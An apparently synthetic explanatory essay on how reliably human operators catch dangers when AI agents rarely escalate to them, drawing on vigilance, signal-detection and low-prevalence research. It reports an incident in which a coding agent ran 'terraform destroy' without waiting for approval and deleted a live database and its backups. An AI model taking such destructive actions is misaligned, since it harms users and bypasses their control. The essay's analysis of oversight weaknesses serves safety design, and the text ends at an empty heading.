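# Human fallbacks in AI oversight: how reliably people respond when a system rarely calls on them

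## What an escalation asks of a person

An escalation occurs when an automated system hands a decision or an alarm to a person because something looks wrong. That person is called a human fallback. Engineers have relied on human fallbacks for decades in chemical plants and cockpits. Companies now rely on them for AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run code, change files and send messages. European law requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The operator is the person who watches the system, answers its alarms or approves its requests. When a system works well, the operator may go weeks or months without meeting a real danger, and how reliably they respond when one comes is an open question.

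Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a platform for online data courses, faced such a moment in February 2026, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what already exists. That record was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the job, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete them and fetched the old record. The agent loaded that record without his noticing. It then printed that it would run "terraform destroy", because this would be cleaner than deleting the items one by one. Grigorev thought this "looked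 logical" and let it run. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it a day later.

The agent announced the command but did not wait for an answer; Grigorev's timeline mentions an automatic approval. Users can make the agent, Claude Code, ask before chosen actions, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). A pause might not have saved the database, since Grigorev had read the agent's reason and found it sound. He now has the agent draft a plan, which he reviews and runs himself. Anyone would read such a plan closely on the first day after losing a database, but the same person may not stop a destructive command on day 180, after half a year of plans that were all fine.

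Many deployed agents depend on people responding reliably when called on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than 5. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate outputs, 74% rely on people to check them. These percentages are rough because the respondents were recruited largely through the researchers' professional networks and the data end in November 2025.

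Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). Of these, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. A Claude model labelled the calls, and Anthropic cannot see what review its customers carry out later. According to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, and human developers review it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) found in talks with Australian industry that firms mostly deploy internal agents whose output staff can review, or external agents with a narrow scope.

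These figures count the people in position but don't measure whether they would notice a bad action. One Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that colleagues "essentially" stop reviewing the code altogether. That is only one person's remark, but a developer who had stopped reviewing code would still be counted as a human in the loop.

### Three jobs under one name

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls human-in-the-loop "a shallow picture of oversight" because it reduces supervision to putting a person into a workflow. One problem is that the phrase covers at least three different jobs, and people fail at them in different ways.

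One job is to watch continuously. Nothing prompts the operator, who has to notice the problem unaided while the system keeps running. There can be a lot to watch. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Laboratory studies of sustained attention are relevant to this job, as are studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars. Railway dead-man controls, which stop the train when the driver lets go of a pedal or handle, were a response to the simpler problem of a driver who has collapsed or left.

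Answering an alarm differs from monitoring because the system detects the possible problem. The operator must respond to the alarm, decide whether it is genuine, and take over if it is. The characteristic failure is that operators stop responding after too many alarms that required no action, and this is best documented in hospitals. Experiments on how long drivers need to take back the wheel also study this kind of work.

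The third job is approving each request, where the system halts before an action until somebody approves it. If the operator is asleep, nothing happens, which is the right result for a destructive command. The danger is that the operator approves too quickly. The evidence is recent, mostly measurements from 2026 of people approving the actions of coding agents.

The same person may approve an agent's actions, watch it work, and answer its questions at different times. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but many experienced users turn this off and watch the agent instead. They also interrupt it more often than beginners do, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. Grigorev was also watching when the destroy message appeared, since he didn't have to answer it. Agents also stop on their own to ask for help. When Claude Code did so, it was most often to offer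 the user a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval before acting made up 11%. Findings about fatigue with approval prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how the same developer responds to a rare, unexpected question.

### The chain from danger to rescue

For a person to avert a harm, four things have to go right in order, and the chance of success is their product:

chance of averting harm = chance the system escalates × chance the operator is present × chance they judge rightly × chance they act in time

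Each factor is conditional on the ones before it: the chance of judging rightly means the chance for an operator who has received the escalation and is there. Suppose the system escalates 95% of dangers, the operator is present for 95% of the escalations, judges 90% of those rightly and acts in time in 90% of the rest. Then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73

so 27 dangers in every hundred get through, although no single factor looks alarming. (The figures are invented for the illustration.) To avert 95% of harms with four equal factors, each would have to reach 0.987. For the continuous watcher "escalates" has to mean something weaker, namely that signs of the danger reach a display the operator could be looking at.

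Multiplying the rates for presence, speed and judgement is valid only if each rate is conditional on the steps before it. An operator on a night shift is more likely to be away from the desk and, if present, more likely to be drowsy and slow. Multiplying a presence rate from the night roster by speed and judgement rates measured on alert volunteers in the afternoon will therefore overestimate the operator's reliability.

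The 0.95 for the first factor is probably too high for today's agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace where errors began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from public collections. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in only 31% of runs, and no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out every run in which a flag led to a rescue, so 31% understates how often agents catch their own mistakes. The flags were also not necessarily calls to a person. Still, if a system escalated only 31% of dangers, the product above would fall to 0.24 with the same operator. An approval prompt triggered by a fixed rule, such as one that halts every deletion, can bring the first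 factor close to 1 for the actions it covers, but it won't stop a harmful action that nobody thought to list.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown from the perspective of organisational design. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer has the capability to act (authority, skill and willingness) and an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Availability corresponds to the first link of the chain, detection and interpretation to judgement, and the two conditions on intervention to acting in time. The paper does not list the overseer's presence separately, but it should be a separate item because a designer can check it with little effort and by quite different means from judgement.

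Grigorev's evening fits the chain well. When the long list of new resources appeared, he was present and judged correctly, but he acted slightly too late to prevent the duplicates. When the destroy command came up, he was present and had the message in front of him, but he misjudged it. He didn't know that the agent had swapped the stored record, and without that fact the agent's explanation made sense.

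### Hits, false alarms and the operator's threshold

"Judging rightly" needs a closer definition, because an operator who refused every command would stop all the dangerous ones but make the system useless. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this, a hit is a signal that the observer reports, a miss is a signal that the observer fails to report, and a false alarm is a report when there was no signal. For an operator who approves commands, the signal is a dangerous command and the report is a refusal.

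The theory treats each case as producing some amount of evidence of danger in the observer's mind. Safe cases produce less on average and dangerous ones more, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The observer reports a danger whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means reluctance to report. The dangerous curve is centred at d′/2 and the safe one at −d′/2, so the shares lying above the threshold are

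hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. The formulas also run backwards. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]. The first row below is their worked example, and the other two rows apply the same formulas to an operator who has got worse.

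| Operator | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| More reluctant to report | 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Less able to tell danger from safety | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Both changes take the hit rate from 0.93 to 0.69. The reluctant operator can still see the difference between safe and dangerous commands and needs a reason to speak up sooner. The less sensitive operator needs better information or rest. Urging that person to be more suspicious would mainly add false alarms. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual scores in research on AI-assisted decisions, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't reveal a shift in the threshold.

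*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule that the evidence required to raise an alarm should rise with the odds that a case is safe, and fall as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2 and one command in every hundred is dangerous. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is c = 2.3, and the operator catches about 10% of the dangerous commands. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is c = 0, and the operator catches 84% but also stops about one safe command in six. A low hit rate can therefore be a reasonable response to the wrong incentives rather than a sign of laziness. For instance, the operator may be a developer who is delayed by every refusal and would not personally bear the loss of a database.

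This is hard to apply to real operators for two reasons. The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, but Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption, and a log of approvals and refusals contains only yes-or-no answers. The more basic problem is that an operator who has met no real danger in six months has no hit rate. The live record contains only false alarms and correct approvals, which are not enough to calculate d′ or c on day 180.

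### Bainbridge's argument

Research on automation gave reason to expect day 180 to be worse long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and flight decks, describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation damages the operator's ability to do either.

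Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody must then notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also odd to ask operators to check that a computer is controlling the plant correctly when the company installed it because it does so better than they do.

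Taking over would be difficult even if operators never lost concentration. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall. The operator lacks a current picture of the plant as well. People who controlled processes by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Takeovers also usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so they require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

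Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and its general argument cannot support the claim that monitoring by eye is "humanly impossible". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects more broadly that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, even though few of its solutions would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge's account allows for such adaptation, since the operator is there to deal with what the designer did not foresee.

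For AI agents, the argument about loss of skill applies more widely than the half-hour limit. The limit applies to someone watching a display where almost nothing happens, not to a developer who answers a permission prompt every minute. Loss of skill threatens all three jobs. The Amazon engineer who spoke to Nolan also said that even technically skilled staff are moving from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who has not planned a deployment by hand for six months is less able to check an agent's explanation of why a deletion is safe, and may have no other account of the system to compare it with.

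## Estimating how far attention falls during one watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit goes back to the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was commissioned in 1943 to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory, where he could count what people missed.

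### Mackworth's clock

The participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and this double jump was the signal they had to report. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. At those rates, one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal, and a two-hour watch contained between 48 and 72 signals.

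Some participants watched for one hour, others for two, and a third group for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Participants missed far more double jumps after the first 30 minutes, and performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. The group with the break recovered fully. Hemmerich and colleagues place the steep drop slightly earlier, within the first 30 minutes, and describe a gentler decline over the rest of the two hours. Half an hour is therefore only a rough estimate of how quickly the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals during a watch, sets in.

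Mackworth also tried two additions to the two-hour watch. In one, participants had to listen for instructions by telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned these participants to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

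Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, add that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline, and that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They count the telephone call as an interruption, but the caller also urged the participant on, so either the ringing or the message could have helped. The failure of the danger-zone warning suggests it was the ringing. A memo reminding operators how much depends on them is therefore unlikely to improve their attention much in the second hour of a watch.

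People who still notice the signal also take longer to respond. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, response times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and fell again after an interruption, with a larger drop after a longer one. A long watch can therefore lower both the chance that a person judges correctly and the chance that they act in time.

### Reluctant, less able, or not looking

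Mackworth counted missed signals, which can rise for several reasons. The table shows how the hit and false-alarm rates change when an operator begins the watch with a d′ of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0, and then only one thing about the operator changes. The last two columns give the d′ and c that an experimenter would calculate from those rates.

| Change since the start of the watch | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
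|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Demands more evidence before reporting | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Tells danger from safety less well | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Does not look 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The false-alarm rate again separates the reluctant operator from the less able one, because it falls for the first and rises for the second. An operator who looks away 18% of the time reports nothing during those spells, which multiplies both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by 0.82. The formulas then return a lower d′ and a higher c, even though the operator is as perceptive and as willing to report as before whenever they are looking. Klein and Feltmate trace the idea of such lapses to Jerison and Pickett, who argued in 1963 that an observer keeps deciding whether to attend to the display. They point out that these lapses are hard to distinguish from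 a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

The false-alarm rates in the table are high enough to measure, but people raise hardly any false alarms in most vigilance experiments. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if false alarms start near zero, an observer who becomes more reluctant to respond cannot produce noticeably fewer of them, so the change looks like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 4 moves the criterion from 1 to 1.5 between the first and second half of a watch, with 500 harmless events in each half. Hits fall from 84% to 69%, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so the experimenter may well count none in either half. If the experimenter then replaces both zeros with the same small value, d′ will appear to have dropped by 0.5 even though it has not changed.

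Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to the problem, they have disagreed about whether observers become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. In 1963, according to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion becomes stricter as time passes, although the hit rate in their experiments had not fallen. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a fall in d′, the measure of sensitivity, among people who watched a clock hand for brief pauses. One difference between the experiments was that Jane Mackworth and Taylor's participants had to respond about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less.

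### Why the event rate matters

An event is anything the observer has to judge, harmless or not, and the event rate is how quickly events arrive. The signal rate counts only the events the observer is supposed to catch. A display can show 30 events a minute but a real danger only once a year. Jane Mackworth asked people to watch for occasional brighter flashes and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

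Raja Parasuraman added a second condition in 1979. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone in a burst of noise, and could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, almost certainly because listeners had become more reluctant to report a signal.

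A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) then suggested that losses of sensitivity were much more common. Sensitivity fell over the watch in the vast majority of its 138 experimental conditions, which came from 42 studies. The average effect size was 0.71, which is the drop from the first period to the last divided by a measure of the leftover variation. For sensory judgements that relied on memory, the predicted effect still rose with the event rate, from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1 at the fastest. However, the seven conditions with slow sensory events and no load on memory had an average effect of 0.91, which Parasuraman's rule would not predict.

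A person watching a coding agent run one command after another faces a high event rate and must compare each command with a plan held in memory. By Parasuraman's rule, this arrangement is the most likely to make the operator worse at telling danger from safety. A person watching an alarm panel that changes once an hour is more likely to become reluctant or stop looking. But commands are symbols that must be interpreted, unlike flashes or tones, and only 8 of See and colleagues' 138 conditions combined symbolic material with a load on memory. Those eight averaged a little under 0.8.

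Attention may decline less when the work consists of judging meaning. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* modelled people doing a cognitive monitoring task as either attentive or guessing. They lapsed into guessing more often as time went on, but their judgements while attentive became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, so the effect on their answers was modest.

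### Newer attempts to settle the dispute

The studies combined in the meta-analysis had near-zero false alarms, so its estimate has the same problem they do. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this might explain much of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe the experiment that the three designed to show how. Participants read a series of words and reported any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects. The second group also saw a few lures, which named animals without four legs and tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the lures, however, people had become more reluctant to report a word but no less able to tell the two apart.

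Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that very low false-alarm rates distort estimates of the criterion as well as sensitivity, because both come from the same model. They also pointed to the size and consistency of the effect in See and colleagues' meta-analysis. The first objection is fair, but it weakens the older evidence on both sides and doesn't restore the case for a loss of sensitivity. The second is weaker, since averaging 138 conditions cannot remove an error that many of them share.

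Researchers can now rely less on false alarms by varying the signal from barely visible to obvious and plotting how often people report it at each strength. If people become more reluctant to report, the curve shifts toward stronger signals. If they become less sensitive, the curve gets less steep. If they are sometimes not looking, they miss some obvious signals, and the curve levels off below 100%.

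*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared such curves for 99 young adults in the first and last parts of a watch and found all three changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) later reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task and found robust changes only in reluctance and lapses, not in sensitivity.

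*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test designed for the purpose. Its 356 participants had to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a limit. The marks appeared in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, a pace the researchers chose because it should encourage a loss of sensitivity. Over time, people became more reluctant to report a signal, lapsed more often, and were less inclined to guess that a signal was there when they guessed. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and traced that result to a badly specified model.

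Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Their participants saw a stream of images, of which 90% lasted 1.64 seconds and 10% lasted 2.04 seconds, and had to label every image short or long. This let the researchers identify missing answers, which in Mackworth's task would have looked the same as decisions that nothing had happened. Hits and false alarms both fell over successive blocks of about five minutes. The criterion rose, and d′ did not measurably change. Participants also left more images unanswered, but this did not account for the rise in the criterion.

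Klein and Feltmate, whose review appeared before the two 2026 experiments, conclude that lapses and scarce false alarms can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but that this doesn't justify ruling out a real loss in every kind of watch. They call for repeating the old comparisons of tasks and event rates with sounder methods. Skinner and Giesbrecht conclude that a detection rate alone cannot show what has changed, and recommend tasks that produce enough false alarms to measure. The 2026 results shift the evidence further toward increased reluctance and lapses, which now look like the usual causes of the decrement. Some fast tasks may still cause a real loss of sensitivity, but 0.71 is not a trustworthy estimate of its size.

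This is mildly good news for designers, because an operator in the second hour can probably still recognise a dangerous command when looking straight at it. It also makes a drop in interventions hard to interpret on its own. If an operator stops an agent ten times in the first hour and four times in the second, the agent may have behaved better, or the operator may have become more reluctant to intervene or stopped reading.

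### Exhaustion, boredom and wandering thoughts

Resource theories try to explain why people become reluctant or look away. They hold that watching for rare signals is hard work, which uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. Fraulini and colleagues defend this view with evidence that people find such tasks stressful and demanding. Blood flow in the brain also speeds up when a watch begins and then slows as performance declines, and it slows more when the task requires people to remember a standard. This pattern fits exhaustion, but it would fit equally well if people had stopped making an effort, since a brain doing less work presumably needs less blood.

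Other theories propose that the task is so boring that people become less alert and their attention drifts. A related theory is that people keep the same mental capacity throughout but gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Opportunity-cost theories treat the decline as a choice in which people weigh the value of continuing to watch against whatever else they could be thinking about.

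Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, describe how these theories' predictions differ. Exhaustion should reduce performance most when events come quickly, and boredom when they come slowly. If people are weighing benefits against drawbacks, performance on one task may improve while performance on another gets worse. Rann and Almor tested this by having 123 people do a simulated driving task and a target-detection task together for about 12 minutes. Performance on different measures began to decline at different times, especially when targets came quickly, which they read as support for a mixture of the theories. Watching a quiet screen is quite different from doing two tasks at once for 12 minutes, and it gives boredom longer to build up.

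Experiments that change people's motivation separate the theories better. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, report that in two sets of studies greater motivation and interest reduced the decline over time. People's minds wandered less, and they were less tempted by other media. Exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain this, because someone who tries harder should use up a limited capacity at least as fast. It also doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a short message is unlikely to have restored that capacity. The failure of urging doesn't contradict these studies, because telling people that a task matters doesn't necessarily make it interesting or worth their while.

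A more specific explanation for the increased reluctance to report signals is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than actually come, and adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate discuss an analysis of 30 published studies in which Craig found that observers tended to report too many signals at first and then cut back until the number of reports roughly matched the number of signals. This is partly sensible, because the best threshold for reporting depends on how likely danger is. But it is dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, because the observer is matching the frequency of signals and ignoring the harm of missing one.

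Craig's account fits the results of McCarley, Gyles and colleagues well, and together they make it unlikely that exhaustion is the only cause of the decline. Klein and Feltmate doubt that there will ever be a single explanation and think that several causes often operate at once. The cause matters in practice because exhausted operators need rest, whereas operators who have learned that nothing ever happens need a reason to expect that something will, which a longer break would not give them.

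### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers with nothing at stake. Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026), in *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, searched for studies of vigilance in actual occupations and found only twelve, covering military work, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance consistently declined within 5 to 15 minutes of starting. But the studies rely heavily on laboratory simulations, so they mostly show that the decline persists with different tasks and participants, and are weaker evidence about real shifts.

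The reported effects in these studies look enormous, with partial η² often above 0.7. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, partial η² compares the effect of time with the variation that remains after stable differences between people are removed. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) therefore goes too far when it interprets these values as showing that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. Suppose 20 people lose an average of 2 percentage points over a watch, and the standard deviation of their losses is 1.3 points. Partial η² is then 0.71, even though few people would worry about a fall from 90% to 88%. A high value shows that nearly everyone declined, but designers also need to know how many percentage points performance fell.

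In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 new applications of it to vigilance, roughly half of them in industrial settings. According to Klein and Feltmate, people consistently adopted a stricter criterion as time passed, which often explained the whole decline in hits. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. These results agree quite well with the 2026 experiments and make it less likely that only laboratory volunteers grow more reluctant to report a signal.

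The main objection to applying laboratory findings at work is that experienced operators compensate for falling attention. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker cite Mackie (1987), who argued that the findings do not always carry over, and a study of nuclear power plants by Mumaw and colleagues (2000). In some workplaces, experienced operators use their understanding of the situation and procedures to decide what to check and when, rather than waiting for a display to change. A developer may similarly glance at an agent's routine edits but read closely whenever it touches a live database.

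Sharpe, Horne and Blacker accept that experience can reduce the decline but doubt that it can eliminate it. Their best example is a comparison of expert and novice lifeguards, in which detection began to decline after as little as five minutes. Experience, working memory and the number of swimmers all affected the decline, but none eliminated it. The three authors suggest that attention may have a fixed biological limit, though they concede that this is unproven. The studies of motivation are evidence against a limit that people always reach after the same amount of time.

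Experience protects operators only against dangers they know to look for, and Grigorev was not looking for a swapped record. Operators also need to know the process to compensate, and Bainbridge expected them to lose that knowledge as automation took over. Results from veterans who ran a plant by hand for years may therefore overstate how well people who have only supervised would perform.

The experiments that best separate reluctance to respond from lost sensitivity are also among the least like a real night shift. To calculate d′ reliably, researchers need false alarms, and they get them by making signals frequent or hard to distinguish from harmless events. In the experiment by Skinner and colleagues, one image in ten was a signal, compared with about one movement in a hundred or fewer on Mackworth's clock. Klein and Feltmate recall that Jerison objected to this approach decades ago.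 He thought that the scarcity of false alarms might be an essential part of keeping watch, and that a task altered to produce more of them might no longer measure the same thing.

### How long a watch can be

These studies do not establish a single safe length for a watch. In the image task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, where people look for pictures that stay up slightly too long, detection drops within three minutes. In the occupational simulations it drops within 5 to 15 minutes, and on Mackworth's clock over roughly half an hour. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker note that the field has no agreed standard for how long someone may monitor continuously. A designer who relies on an operator to notice problems unaided should treat an uninterrupted half hour as a long watch, and should not assume that attention holds up in shorter ones.

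It is safer to measure the decline on the actual display, at the actual event rate and for the full planned watch. The results need to be broken down by time, because a two-hour average hides the difference between a fresh operator and a tired one. A ten-minute test measures something close to the best case. For the more reluctant operator in the table, the hit rate falls from 84% to 69% during a watch. If nothing else changes, that drop lowers the illustrative chance of averting a harm, given in the previous section, from 0.73 to 0.60.

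These limits matter less for an operator who does other work until an alarm sounds. Permission prompts likewise make a developer look back at the screen, but the developer may grow less willing to refuse with each harmless request.

Six months of uneventful work differs from a two-hour watch. Mackworth's participants saw a double jump every two minutes or so and had good reason to expect more, and half an hour's rest was enough to restore their performance. If operators also recover between shifts, the hourly decline would not accumulate from one day to the next, but the level at which they start each watch could still change over months. Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer list long-term vigilance among the critical gaps in the occupational research.

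A made-up case shows how much that starting level could matter. Suppose the operator in the table, with a d′ of 2, raises the criterion by 0.5 during every watch. On the first day, the criterion goes from 0 to 0.5 and hits fall from 84% to 69%. If months without a danger have raised the starting criterion to 1, the same operator's hits fall from 50% to 31% during the watch on day 180. A two-hour study of new volunteers would measure the shift of 0.5 correctly but report hit rates of 84% and 69%, which are too high for day 180.

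## Estimating what months without a failure do

Rest can restore the attention that operators lose during a watch. But months of uneventful work also teach them that the system rarely fails, and rest doesn't make them forget that. A company could therefore schedule shifts and breaks perfectly and still have a poor fallback on day 180. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare the first ten minutes of a watch on day 1 with the first ten minutes on day 180, since the operator is fresh both times.

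There is very little direct evidence about how people respond after months without a failure. The best field studies followed drivers for four weeks, and they recorded distraction rather than missed dangers. Laboratory experiments are even shorter, but they suggest that operators could miss more dangers after a long period without failures, because they may demand more evidence before reporting a danger and may check less often.

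### Why people miss rare dangers

Prevalence is the share of inspected cases that are dangerous. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the psychological research on prevalence to a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. In a typical experiment, people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a simulated suitcase, and the researchers vary how many pictures contain one. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Across many tasks, lowering the prevalence has raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

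Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), drawn from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion was stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. These standard deviations mostly reflect the spread between participants, so the 1.80 doesn't translate directly into a hit rate. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which is probably overestimated because the smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with usable data.

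One leading account of these experiments adds another threshold for how long a person searches before concluding that nothing is there. Someone who approves an agent's plans might read the line that deletes a database and not find it alarming enough, or might stop reading before reaching it.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in a normal clinical setting and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. If their sensitivity was equal in both settings, their criterion differed by about 0.65. Airport screeners and drivers show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

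Many real dangers are far rarer than 1%. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

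These frequencies are for particular kinds of item, so a player could find illegal items regularly and still miss a kind that hardly ever appeared. Similarly, a developer who often rejects an agent's clumsy edits may be no better prepared for a swapped infrastructure record. But the 27% is a poor estimate for such a developer, because the players had nothing at stake and little practice at recognising the rarest items. That lack of practice could have lowered their sensitivity to those items as well as making them more reluctant to report them.

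The meta-analysis is a poor guide to dangers this rare, since it included no comparisons with a prevalence below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect on the criterion grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between two conditions. If that linear trend continued below 1%, a fall from 1% to 0.01% would make almost no further difference, because it is less than one percentage point. Mitroff and Biggs instead reported a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by a similar amount. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that detection levels off below 1%.

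The shift towards a stricter criterion was also 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the feedback at low prevalence confirms that nothing was there. Separate experiments on road hazards and on leukaemia cells found no reliable shift towards caution about reporting when people received no feedback.

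Operators of AI agents get partial feedback. Nobody marks each approval right or wrong, but a developer who approves a command and sees nothing break learns that approving it was harmless. A reviewer whose mistakes surface months later gets much less of this feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate how far their criterion will move.

### What a rational operator would do

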